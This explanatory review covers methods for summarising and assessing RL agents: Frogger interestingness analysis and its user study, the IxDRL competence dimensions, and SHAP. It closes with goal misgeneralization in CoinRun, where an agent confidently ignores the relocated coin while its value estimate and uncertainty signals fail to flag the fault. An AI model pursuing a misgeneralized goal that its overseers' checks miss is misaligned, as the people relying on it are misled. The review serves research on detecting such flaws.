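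Sequeira and Gervasio find the best route with a variant of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method that normally adds up the weights of the steps in each path through a network to find the path with the lowest total weight. To apply it to probabilities, people usually set each step's weight to the negative logarithm of its probability. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the path with the lowest total weight is also the most likely one. In the example, the short route has a total weight of about 0.21 and the long one about 4.16.

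When there are several local maxima, the analysis finds the most likely route to each, multiplies the route's probability by the value of the maximum, and keeps the route with the highest result. A maximum worth 1,000 that the agent reaches with a probability of 0.1 scores 100, so it beats one worth 100 with a probability of 0.8, which scores 80. The chosen sequence may therefore show an unlikely success rather than the agent's typical behavior.

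This rule fails when values are negative, as they are for an agent that has received only penalties. Multiplying a negative value by a small probability brings it closer to zero, so among maxima with the same negative value, the one the agent is least likely to reach ranks highest. Shifting all the values to make them positive would fix this, though the size of the shift would affect which maximum ranks highest.

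The routes are also limited by what the agent observes. Two positions that look the same to the agent are a single point in the network, so a route can join the start of one journey to the end of another, even if no frog could make the whole trip.

### Further elements

The appendix to the 2020 paper describes elements that Sequeira and Gervasio left out of their user study. The table lists the main ones, apart from the ancient states described above.

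| Level | Element | What it picks out |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Certain and uncertain transitions | Actions whose next state is easy or hard to predict |
| Task | Reward outliers | Actions with an unusually high or low average reward |
| Behaviour | Coverage and dispersion | How many of the possible observations occurred, and how evenly |
| Behaviour | Associated features | Features that often or rarely occur together |
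| Behaviour | Value outliers | Actions with unusually high or low Q-values |
| Behaviour | Prediction outliers | Actions whose Q-values needed unusually large or small corrections |
| Combined | Variance outliers | States where the change in value at the next step varies unusually much or little |
| Combined | Contradictory values | States where the actions with high rewards and those with high Q-values differ |
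| Combined | Contradictory goals | Local maxima that the designer did not list as goals |

The analysis finds associated features with the data-mining techniques used on supermarket purchases, treating each observation as a basket and each feature in it as an item.

Uncertain transitions concern the environment, unlike the entropy of the agent's choices, which concerns its behaviour. The agent that could see cars from far away had 20 uncertain transitions, while the best agent had nine. Many of the 20 involved moving up near the left edge of the road, where the agent couldn't see cars about to enter the screen.

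Prediction error is the difference between a Q-value and the sum of the reward the agent then receives and the discounted value of the next state. In Frogger, the best agent had the largest average error (270) and the worst agent the smallest (30), so a large error does not necessarily indicate a poor agent. Sequeira and Gervasio explain that the best agent had encountered extreme situations, where the choice of action determined whether the reward was very high or very low. The worst agent never got near a lilypad, so it had fewer chances to make large errors.

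Contradictory values address the problem of the coin and the key. The analysis turns the immediate rewards of the available actions into proportions, does the same with their Q-values, and compares the two using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The coin has all of the immediate reward but only 13% of the total Q-value, which gives a divergence of about 0.71. A high divergence marks a state where the agent may surprise an onlooker, and an explanation can then show what the action with the lower immediate reward leads to.

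To detect contradictory goals, the designer has to list the expected goals in advance. In Frogger, the only expected goal was to face a lilypad. All the maxima of the best agent and of the agent with long vision matched this goal, but none of the three maxima of the agent with the excessive river penalty did. The check therefore exposed the faulty reward without anyone watching a game. This is one case with a very obvious fault, but it suggests that these elements could also serve as automatic tests.

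### Why the counts include training

Users of the framework choose which part of the agent's history to analyse. Sequeira and Gervasio used 2,000 games from training and 2,000 played afterwards with the finished policy. They argue that training data keeps information the final policy no longer shows, such as which situations were hard to learn. Data from the finished agent alone would represent its policy better but could miss these difficulties.

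The disadvantage is that the counts mix exploration with settled behaviour. Suppose the agent visited a state 1,000 times in training, choosing at random, and 1,000 times afterwards, always going left. The combined probabilities are 0.625 for left and 0.125 for each of the other three actions, which gives a normalised entropy of 0.77, although the entropy of the finished agent's behaviour in that state is 0.

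In the later Frogger games, the agents nearly always took the action with the highest Q-value, so almost all of the variation in their choices must come from training. An "uncertain" state is therefore mainly one where the agent took a long time to settle on an action, and the agent may no longer hesitate there. Sequeira and Gervasio mention computing the entropy instead from the agent's policy, if it has an explicit one, or from its Q-values. Either method would better indicate when a trained agent needs help.

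The video clips came only from the later games. Clips from training would have shown mistakes due to exploration, and the researchers also wanted viewers to see how the agent had learned to handle situations that were rare or uncertain during training. A viewer may therefore see an agent deal confidently with a state that the framework labels uncertain. States that the agent encountered only in training can't appear in the clips, even though they may include some it learned to avoid.

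### Choosing clips that differ

The framework prioritizes extreme examples, such as the most frequently visited state. Each clip in a summary shows the selected moment with an equal number of steps before and after it. In Frogger, a clip had 21 steps, or about five seconds of play. A sequence from a minimum to a maximum forms a longer clip of up to 80 steps. Early trials showed that viewers sometimes couldn't tell which part of a clip mattered, so Sequeira and Gervasio added a fade-in and fade-out to each clip.

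When a summary already has its full number of clips, $k$, and a new candidate comes up, the framework considers all $k+1$ clips and drops one. It keeps the set for which the following product is highest:

$$\max_{i \ne j} d(s_i, s_j) \times \min_{i \ne j} d(s_i, s_j)$$

Here $d$ measures how different two moments are. The first factor rewards a set that covers a wide range, and the second penalises near-duplicates. In Frogger, $d$ was the difference in game score, which favours clips from different stages of the game.

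Suppose a summary has room for three clips and holds moments scoring 0, 10 and 90 when one scoring 50 comes up. Keeping the old set gives 90 × 10 = 900. Replacing the clip at 10 gives 90 × 40 = 3,600, the highest of the four possible results, so the summary now shows the moments at 0, 50 and 90.

Unlike HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which weighs importance as well as variety, this rule ignores how rare, uncertain or bad a moment is, so it can choose a milder example over a striking one because it comes from another stage of the game. The rule also depends heavily on the choice of distance. The difference between two clips' scores may not reflect how much their manoeuvres differ. If an agent's score never changes, every distance is 0 and the rule can't distinguish between the agent's clips.

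Monotonous behaviour also limits the other analyses. Sequeira and Gervasio note that the framework can't separate good moments from bad ones if all of an agent's states have high values, and that an agent that always acts the same way has no uncertain moments.

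## What people learned about three Frogger agents

Sequeira and Gervasio trained three Frogger agents, two of them with a deliberate flaw, so that they would already know each agent's strengths and weaknesses. They then showed people short summaries and asked what each agent could and couldn't do, to test whether people learn anything true from such clips.

### Three agents with known flaws

All three agents learned by ordinary Q-learning with a table of Q-values, not a deep network. Bringing two frogs to the lilypads completed a level, after which the cars and logs moved faster. The player lost a life if a car hit the frog, if the frog fell into the river or drifted off the screen on a log, or if the player used up the 100 moves allowed for a level. A game ended after three lost lives or 300 steps. Reaching a lilypad earned a reward of 5,000, and dying normally brought a penalty of 200.

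The *optimized* agent detected cars at a moderate distance, which the researchers had tuned for good play. The *high-vision* agent detected them from more than twice as far away but could not tell a distant car from a close one, so it crossed the road very cautiously and often ran out of moves.

The *fear-water* agent had the same vision as the optimized one, but its river penalty was excessive, at 10,000, twice the reward for reaching a lilypad. Its Q-values also started at 0 instead of 5,000. High starting values encourage exploration because untried actions look better than tried ones. This agent had less incentive to explore, and it never reached a lilypad. Since it differed from the optimized agent in two ways, the comparison can't show how much each change contributed.

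| Results over the 2,000 games after training | Optimized | High-vision | Fear-water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean level reached | 4.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Lives lost in the river | 2,395 | 411 | 0 |
| Lives lost to cars | 1,051 | 888 | 3,604 |
| Lives lost by running out of moves | 14 | 3,027 | 2,396 |
| Lives lost per game | 1.73 | 2.16 | 3.00 |

### What participants saw and answered

Sequeira and Gervasio recruited 82 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid each $7.50. They kept 77, excluding five who got two or fewer of the five quiz questions about the game right or who finished in under six minutes, about the time it takes to watch all the videos once.

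The study compared 11 kinds of summary. Six each contained four clips of a single type: maxima, minima, certain, uncertain, frequent or infrequent moments. Three were mixed, with two clips from each end of a scale, such as two minima and two maxima. One had one clip of each of the six types, and the last was a single sequence from a minimum to a maximum.

Each person saw six of the 11 kinds, picked at random, so about 42 people judged each kind. Every time, they watched three videos on one page, one for each agent, in random order. The researchers had removed the level, score, lives and remaining moves from the screen. Participants then answered four questions about each player, which the researchers compared with its record in the 2,000 later games:

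- **Time:** In which of four regions (river, middle grass, road, bottom grass) does the player normally spend more time? The correct answer was the share of game time in each region.
- **Practice:** In which regions does it need more practice? The correct answer was the number of deaths in each region, leaving out lives lost by running out of moves.
- **Level:** Is it capable of reaching advanced levels? Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and the correct answer was the mean level reached.
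- **Help:** Does it need help to be better at the game? This used the same scale, and the correct answer was the mean number of lives lost per game.

Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They were told to judge how each player would play in general, not just how it had done in the clips.

### Turning answers into scores

A rating from 1 to 5 is on a different scale from a mean level of 4.6, so Sequeira and Gervasio turned both the answers and the game records into probability distributions and measured how far apart the distributions were.

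The researchers scored answers to the questions about regions, and comparisons between the agents, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which also identifies contradictory values. It averages the distribution given in the answers and the true distribution, then measures how far each is from that average, so a score of 0 means that they match. If the true shares for three agents are 70%, 20% and 10%, answers that amount to 60%, 30% and 10% give a divergence of 0.01, while answers that amount to 20%, 70% and 10% give 0.21.

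The researchers converted ratings to shares with the Boltzmann formula, which gives a value $x$ a weight of $e^{x/T}$ and divides it by the sum of all the weights. Lowering the temperature $T$ increases the effect of a difference in ratings. A lead of half a point gives an agent 1.6 times its rival's weight when $T$ is 1, and about 148 times when $T$ is 0.1. Sequeira and Gervasio do not report the temperature, so readers can't work out from a score how far the original ratings were off.

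For the level and help ratings of each agent on its own, the researchers rescaled the values to run from 0 to 1, drew one bell curve for the ratings and another for the game results, and computed the Hellinger distance between them. This distance is 0 when the curves coincide and 1 when they don't overlap, and it depends on their widths as well as their centres.

### Which agent is better, and which needs help

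The table shows how far people's relative judgements of the three agents diverged from the truth. Lower is better.

| Summary | Level | Help |
|---|---|---|
| Maxima | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Minima | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Certain | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Frequent | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Maxima and minima | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Certain and uncertain | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Frequent and infrequent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
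| One clip of every type | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Single sequence | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Frequent moments gave the best result on the question about level and the worst on the question about help, and infrequent moments gave almost the reverse. One likely reason is that clips of ordinary play show how far each frog usually gets. The optimized agent's frequent states included riding on logs, while the high-vision agent's were on the road and the fear-water agent's were on the road and the middle grass. But these clips may contain few deaths, which would make it hard to tell which frog needed help. Mixing the two types of moments gave a low divergence on both questions.

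Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that minima and infrequent moments can make people believe that all the agents fail equally, but this doesn't fully explain the scores. Equal ratings would give each of the three agents a share of one third, and the divergence could then not exceed 0.46, whatever the truth was. At a score of 0.92, most of the weight in the converted ratings must have fallen on the wrong agents. Either people who saw infrequent moments clearly preferred a worse agent, or they rated the agents almost equally and a low temperature in the conversion magnified a small difference. The second explanation fits the researchers' description better, and it would mean that the viewers' error was much smaller than 0.92 suggests.

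The single sequence did well on both questions. The fear-water agent's highest-valued situation was at the edge of the river with a car behind it, so its sequence probably ended on the bank, while the optimized agent's ended on a log in front of a lilypad, a difference viewers could see at once. The sequence was less useful for judging the high-vision agent by itself. The Hellinger distance for that agent's level was 0.91, and Sequeira and Gervasio suspect that people overestimated the agent after seeing it succeed. The agent's main weakness was running out of moves, which a short clip without a move counter can't show.

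People were most confident after the single sequence and least confident after the summary with every type of clip. However, the kind of summary had no significant overall effect on confidence at the study's threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.047). The difference between these two had a p-value of 0.00075, but it was the largest of 55 possible pairwise differences, so it is weak evidence unless the p-value was already corrected for the number of comparisons.

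### Where the agents spend time and need practice

The next table shows the divergence for the questions about regions.

| Summary | Time: optimized | Time: high-vision | Time: fear-water | Practice: optimized | Practice: high-vision | Practice: fear-water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxima | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Minima | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Certain | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
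| Uncertain | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Frequent | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Infrequent | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Maxima and minima | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Certain and uncertain | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Frequent and infrequent | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| One clip of every type | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
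| Single sequence | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.62 |

The best summary depended on where the agent had difficulty. The high-vision agent's uncertain moments were mostly on the road, where it spent much of its time, so they gave people an accurate idea of how much time it spent there (0.04). Its maxima were in the river, and people who saw only these got a very different impression (0.70). For the fear-water agent, the minima worked best because they all occurred on the middle grass, where it spent most of its time.

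No summary did well at showing where the fear-water agent needed practice, partly because the study measured this by counting where the agent died. The agent never died in the river because it stayed out of it, so the scoring treated "river" as a mistake. But "river" was a sensible answer, since Sequeira and Gervasio say that the agent's greatest difficulty was jumping onto logs. For the high-vision agent, the count leaves out the 70% of lost lives that were due to running out of moves.

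The scoring also reflects only how the answers compare across regions. Each region would get a 25% share whether everyone ticked all four or everyone ticked none, so the scores can't distinguish a player who seems to need practice everywhere from one who seems to need none.

### Why the fear-water agent's distances are close to 1

On the level and help questions, the fear-water agent had a Hellinger distance of 0.98 or 0.99 with every kind of summary. Sequeira and Gervasio take this to show that people misjudged the agent whatever they saw. For two bell curves with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the distance $H$ is given by:

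$$H^2 = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{4(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}\right)$$

The agent never got past level 1 and lost exactly three lives in every game, so its results had a standard deviation of 0. This makes the square root 0 and the distance 1, whatever the means are. The next table shows how the distance changes as the true results vary less, if people's average rating is exactly right and their ratings have a standard deviation of 0.25.

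| Standard deviation of the true results | Hellinger distance |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.025 | 0.75 |
| 0.0025 | 0.93 |
| 0.00025 | 0.98 |

The scores of 0.98 and 0.99 are therefore almost no help in judging whether people understood the fear-water agent, because they would have been about as high if the average viewer had judged it perfectly. The comparison between agents is better evidence. For seven of the 11 summaries, the divergence on which agent needed help was 0.06 or less, which is possible only if people tended to see that the fear-water agent needed it most.

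The same problem affects the other two agents less, because their results varied. The high-vision agent's distances for level ranged from 0.48 with minima to 0.96 with infrequent moments, so the kind of summary made a difference for that agent.

### Do bad moments and balance help?

Sequeira and Gervasio's main conclusions are that summaries need to include bad moments and should balance them with good ones, and that no single kind of summary suits every agent.

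They support the first by pointing out that minima and uncertain moments produced the most significant differences in people's answers. This shows that these clips changed people's answers, but not that they made them more accurate. They did improve accuracy for the high-vision agent, giving two of the lowest distances for its level and doing well on its need for help. For the optimized agent, they gave the two highest distances for level (0.56 and 0.47), apparently because viewers underrated a good player after seeing it in trouble. Bad moments seem most useful when an agent has a weakness that doesn't show when it plays well.

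The evidence for balance is stronger. The four Hellinger distances for the optimized and high-vision agents average between 0.33 and 0.36 for the three mixed summaries, 0.35 for frequent moments alone, and between 0.39 and 0.57 for all the other summaries. On the questions about regions, each mixed summary had a lower average divergence than the mean of its two halves. However, when people compared the agents with each other, certain moments alone did about as well as the best mixed summary.

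Sequeira and Gervasio report that a summary with one clip of every type led to poor perceptions overall, and they suggest that so much variety confused people. The scores only partly support this. The summary was poor for comparing the agents' levels (0.52), but its average divergence on the regions was 0.27, the fourth lowest of the 11 summaries.

The third conclusion is plausible, since the best summary changed with both the agent and the question. But the study had only one agent of each kind, so any general statement about "high-performing agents" rests on a single example. The study reports 154 divergences and distances, each based on the answers of about 42 people, without margins of error. Sequeira and Gervasio tested whether the kind of summary significantly affected people's answers, but not whether one kind made people significantly more accurate than another. They highlighted especially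 high and low scores using cut-offs they chose empirically. Large differences, such as 0.04 against 0.77, are probably meaningful, but a difference between 0.03 and 0.06 may be due to chance.

### Three videos at once, and players who seemed human

All three videos were on the same page, so people may have judged each agent by comparison with the other two. A mediocre player can look good next to the fear-water agent. Sequeira and Gervasio acknowledge this, and for this reason they also scored the relative judgements. People might have rated the agents differently if they had seen each one alone, as someone deciding whether to use a particular system often would.

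The instructions called the agents "players" and did not mention that they were programs, because the researchers wanted participants to believe they were watching people. The researchers also told participants that each of the six rounds had different players, although the same three agents appeared every time. This kept participants from carrying over what they had learned, but it encouraged them to expect the players to behave like people. A person who can dodge traffic will at some point try jumping onto a log, but the fear-water agent wouldn't. Sequeira and Gervasio suspect that some viewers overrated it because they imagined it would eventually cross the river. They recommend adding overall performance figures to the clips, along with a short description of what each clip is meant to show, neither of which was part of the study.

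*I Don't Think So* used the same framework to train three other Frogger agents, and told its 74 participants that they were watching AI agents. The best agent averaged 110,000 points, and the others averaged 55,000 and 50,000. One group watched a separate HIGHLIGHTS summary of each agent and struggled to pick the better one. Some thought the best agent was indecisive, probably because of one clip of its frog hopping back and forth between logs. The other group saw two agents start from the same situation and then diverge. This group did significantly better in all three comparisons, but was no more confident. The 2020 study also showed videos side by side, but the clips came from different situations, so viewers had to work out whether a frog was in trouble because it played badly or because its situation was harder.

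## Measuring interestingness and competence in deep agents

The Frogger analyses work because a few hundred observations keep recurring. A deep agent that plays from the screen may never receive exactly the same input twice, which makes the counts useless. Every state is visited once, so all states are equally rare. The agent takes only one action in each state, so the normalised entropy is always 0 and every choice looks certain. Each state has only one observed successor, so any state whose value rises at the next step counts as a local minimum.

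A neural network produces an estimate even for an input it has never received. *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio, 2022) therefore replaced the counts with quantities from the agent's trained networks. It defined five of these quantities, called dimensions, and *IxDRL* has seven. The purpose also shifted from choosing clips to assessing an agent's competence.

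In both papers, a trained agent plays 1,000 episodes, called traces, while the software records its network outputs at every step. Each dimension is scored once per step from this record, and the scores are meant to lie between −1 and 1. The record covers only the trained agent, so exploration during training doesn't distort it the way it did in Frogger.

| Dimension | What it needs from the agent | What it is meant to measure |
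|---|---|---|
| Value | State values | How good the situation is |
| Goal conduciveness | State values over recent steps | Whether things are improving |
| Incongruity | State values and rewards | Whether the last step went as expected |
| Confidence | Action probabilities | How strongly the policy favours particular actions |
| Riskiness | Q-values or action probabilities | How much a wrong action would matter |
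| Stochasticity | Probability distributions over returns, or over next states and rewards | How much depends on chance |
| Familiarity | Several models that predict the next state | How well the agent knows this part of the environment |

### Value, goal conduciveness and incongruity

Three dimensions use the state value. The simplest only rescales it:

$$\mathcal V(t) = 2\,V_{[0,1]}(s_t) - 1$$

Here $V_{[0,1]}$ is the state value, rescaled so that the lowest value in all the traces is 0 and the highest is 1. A score of 1 marks the best situation this agent encountered, which another agent might rate poorly. The researchers want every score to be available while the agent is still playing, but this one would require setting the scale from earlier traces.

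Goal conduciveness measures how fast the rescaled value is changing:

$$\mathcal G(t) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{1+x^2}}$$

The researchers write this as the sine of the arctangent of $x$, which is equivalent and keeps the score between −1 and 1. Here $x$ is ρ times the slope of the rescaled value, and they set ρ to 100 to make small slopes visible. They estimate the slope from three successive values, for which the standard formula is $(3V_t - 4V_{t-1} + V_{t-2})/2$.

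Incongruity is the prediction error at the latest step, divided by the range of rewards in the task:

$$\mathcal I(t) = \frac{r_t + \gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}$$

It is positive when a step goes better than the agent's value estimate predicted and negative when it goes worse.

Suppose the agent that chose the key over the coin is heading for the chest when a trapdoor drops it five moves from its goal. The discount factor is 0.9, and rewards and state values both range from 0 to 10.

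| Step | State value | Value score | Goal conduciveness | Incongruity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: takes the key | 6.56 | 0.31 | – | – |
| 1: walks on | 7.29 | 0.46 | – | 0 |
| 2: walks on | 8.10 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 3: falls through the trapdoor | 5.90 | 0.18 | −1.00 | −0.28 |
| 4: walks on | 6.56 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0 |

At step 3, the prediction error is 0.9 × 5.90 − 8.10, or about −2.79, which gives an incongruity of −0.28. Incongruity is 0 at the other steps because the value rises exactly as the agent expects. Goal conduciveness is close to its limits throughout. With ρ at 100, a steady rise of 1% of the range per step gives a goal conduciveness of 0.71, so in a short task like this one the score shows little more than the direction of change.

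Dividing by the reward range does not always keep incongruity between −1 and 1. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and a sudden death cuts the state value from 5 to 0, incongruity is −5.

### Confidence and riskiness

Confidence uses the same normalised entropy $J$ as the Frogger analysis, but takes the action probabilities from the policy network instead of estimating them from counts:

$$\mathcal C(t) = 1 - 2J(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))$$

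A policy that gives one of four actions a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each has a confidence of 0.76. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, confidence is −0.36, although the agent still clearly prefers one action. For continuous actions, such as the force a robot applies to a joint, the toolkit measures how widely the policy spreads its choices.

For an agent with Q-values, riskiness is the same as state importance, so it also relies on Q-values for actions the agent has rarely tried. In a toy example in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a network overestimated the values of actions that its data did not cover. If a network overestimates the value of a disastrous action, the gap between that value and the best action's shrinks, and a dangerous state looks safe.

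Agents without Q-values need a substitute. The researchers use the probabilities of the most likely action, $a_1$, and the second most likely, $a_2$:

$$\mathcal R(t) = 2\left(\pi(a_1 \mid s_t) - \pi(a_2 \mid s_t)\right) - 1$$

They suggest that this may reveal states where one action is much worse than all the others, but the formula as printed does the opposite. If three actions have a probability of one third each and the agent never takes the fourth because it is fatal, the riskiness is −1, the lowest possible score. The substitute measures how decisive the policy is, regardless of what is at stake.

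### Stochasticity and familiarity

The last two dimensions concern two sources of uncertainty: chance in the environment and the agent's lack of experience. Stochasticity needs a network that outputs probability distributions instead of single estimates. These can come from models that predict the next state and reward, or from a network that gives each action a distribution over possible returns instead of one Q-value. When such a network assigns probabilities to a fixed list of returns, the toolkit measures the spread of each distribution with Leik's dispersion index:

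$$D = \frac{2}{K-1}\sum_{k} \min(c_k,\ 1-c_k)$$

Here $K$ is the number of possible returns, and $c_k$ is the probability of getting the $k$-th lowest return or less. The index is 0 when one return is certain and 1 when the lowest and highest are equally likely and nothing else can happen. An even spread over all the returns gives about 0.5. The stochasticity score is the average over the available actions $\mathcal A$:

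$$\mathcal S(t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{a \in \mathcal A}\left(1 - 4\,|D_a - 0.5|\right)$$

This formula is also odd as printed, because the score is highest when $D$ is 0.5 and falls to −1 at both ends of its range, so an even gamble between −10 and 10 gets the same score as a guaranteed outcome.

Familiarity needs a set of $K$ models that predict the next state. Each model learns from a different sample of the agent's experience, and the score depends on how far apart their predictions are:

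$$\mathcal F(t) = 1 - \frac{2}{K^2}\sum_{i,j} d(\hat s^{\,i}_{t+1},\ \hat s^{\,j}_{t+1})$$

The distance $d$ between two predictions lies between 0 and 1. Where the agent has plenty of experience, the models should agree and the score should be close to 1. However, the models may agree on a wrong prediction if all their samples lack the same kind of experience.

### Three imperfect agents

The 2022 experiments used a combat task in the strategy game StarCraft II, and *IxDRL* added Breakout and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. The researchers deliberately chose training set-ups that would produce suboptimal agents.

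| | Breakout | Hopper | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Four grey frames of 84 × 84 pixels | 11 positions and speeds | Three map layers of 192 × 144 cells |
| Result in 1,000 traces | Mean reward 110 ± 143 | Mean reward 3,415 ± 105 | 36% won, 25% defeated, 39% out of time |
| Dimensions available | All but familiarity | All seven | All but stochasticity and familiarity |
| Scores per step | 6 | 10 | 13 |

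Some agents have more scores than dimensions because the toolkit computes confidence separately for each of Hopper's three joints, and both confidence and riskiness for each of the four unit types in StarCraft.

The Hopper agent performed very well and had an average value score above 0.5, while the other two agents' averages were negative. The researchers link Hopper's high score to its good performance, but each agent is scored on its own scale, so the score shows that Hopper spent most of its time near the top of its own range. A consistently mediocre agent could do the same. Average incongruity was close to 0 for all three agents, but good and bad surprises cancel out in this average. In StarCraft, incongruity jumped when the agent received aircraft or the enemy received reinforcements.

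Hopper's average confidence was only −0.8. It was highest for the foot joint, where it peaked at about 0.3 as the robot prepared to jump and fell to its lowest in mid-air, when moving the foot has little effect. Much of the low confidence therefore seems to reflect choices that don't matter. The training algorithm also rewards randomness, which would lower the score further. An operator who intervened whenever confidence was low would keep interrupting an agent that was doing well.

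### Grouping traces by their profiles

Sequeira and colleagues describe a whole policy by grouping traces with similar scores and watching videos from each group. In StarCraft, the agent must destroy a command centre. It can first capture secondary targets to gain tanks or aircraft. Aircraft are especially valuable because they can fly over obstacles and the command centre has no air defences. The researchers compared traces with dynamic time warping, which stretches sequences to line them up, so a quick win can match a slow one. They then applied a standard clustering algorithm and chose seven groups.

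| What happened in the group | Value | Confidence | Riskiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marines gain aircraft, which destroy the command centre | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| The same, but all the Marines die (three traces) | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Marines attack an exposed command centre, or die attacking a secondary target | −0.39 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Marauders attack either kind of target but fail or die | −0.48 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
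| Marines gain tanks, then die attacking another target while the tanks wander | −0.69 | −0.26 | −0.13 |
| Marines destroy both secondary targets and gain tanks, then wander | −0.65 | −0.25 | −0.17 |
| Marauders gain tanks, then wander | −0.71 | −0.37 | −0.27 |

In all three groups where the agent gained tanks, its confidence was low and its units wandered, which suggests that it never learned how to use the tanks. A developer could respond by training it more on those situations. The table also shows that riskiness adds little in this task, since it closely follows confidence.

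In Breakout, where each trace covers one life, the agent's average reward was 110, but few traces had a reward near that. The average was above 300 in two of the five groups of traces (296 traces in total) and between 12 and 37 in the other three. One of the successful groups contained 70 traces with the same reward and length, in which the agent cleared the sides of the wall and the ball then bounced along the top. Another 63 traces ended after 166 steps, when the agent missed the same deflected ball. The 1,000 traces therefore contain far fewer than 1,000 independent examples of behaviour.

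The researchers found these groups without using the game score, as they stress, but the value estimate is a prediction of future score, and in Breakout the groups differed mainly in value and stochasticity. They chose five groups for convenience, although their statistical criterion favoured 14. A simple chart of scores would have shown the split between good and bad lives, but not the untrained use of tanks in StarCraft.

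### Which features drive a score

The groups show where an agent behaves differently, but not which features of the task are responsible. To identify these features, the researchers described each moment in StarCraft by 529 readable features, such as the distance to the enemy and the health of each force. They trained a separate model, built from small decision trees, to predict each score from these features. They then applied SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features.

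SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that feature becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could become known. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the computation needed to calculate these values directly grows exponentially with the number of features. The researchers chose tree models partly because SHAP is easier to compute for them.

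Across all traces, the value score depended most on the distance to the command centre, the health of both forces and whether the agent was attacking the centre. To analyse single moments, the researchers look for scores far from the average. In one trace, the agent's normally high confidence in using its aircraft dropped suddenly around step 85. In the video, the aircraft turned away from the command centre while the ground units engaged enemy troops, and the most influential features in the SHAP analysis matched this. The researchers suggest keeping ground units out of fights once the agent has aircraft, or changing the reward to encourage this. They did not test either remedy, so the idea that the ground fighting caused the problem remains a hypothesis.

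The SHAP results also call for caution because they explain the tree models' predictions. Those models were too inaccurate for goal conduciveness and incongruity, so the researchers left both out. They also tested the models on randomly chosen steps from the same traces used for training. Neighbouring steps are very similar, so the models may be less accurate on new games.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) identifies a deeper limitation. In one of its grids, moving north is always best, and the expected return is 8 from both squares in the lower row and 9 from both in the upper row. Without the agent's position, the predicted return is 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the lower row changes the prediction to 8, so the row gets a Shapley value of −0.5. Yet knowing the row never changes the agent's move or its return. A SHAP chart for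 the value score therefore shows what affects the agent's forecast, which may differ from the information it needs to play well. For this reason, *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) separates explanations of behaviour, outcomes and predictions.

### A confident agent with the wrong goal

Competence depends on a standard that comes from outside the agent. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) defines competence by the skills and behaviours that an evaluator expects from an agent carrying out a task to a desired standard. The confidence score measures only how concentrated the policy's probabilities are, so an agent can score highly while choosing the wrong action.

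Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced such an agent in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The agent's success rate can hide this fault because the coin is often on its path. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained like this collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent.

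The value estimate wouldn't reveal the mistake either. Langosco and colleagues compared estimates for 950 images and found them much higher at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. A value score based on these estimates would make the agent appear to be succeeding as it left the coin behind. The estimate also didn't match the agent's behaviour. It was highest just before the end wall, but when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent walked through it in all 114 cases.

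Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether low confidence could serve as a warning. Their CoinRun agent let an expert choose the action whenever its uncertainty passed a threshold. Across 1,000 levels, all five measures of uncertainty they tried, including the entropy on which the confidence score is based, helped the agent collect more coins than it did alone. But the agent rarely asked for help when it came to the coin. It mostly asked at the far right wall, after its mistake. Asking equally often but at random moments worked significantly better.

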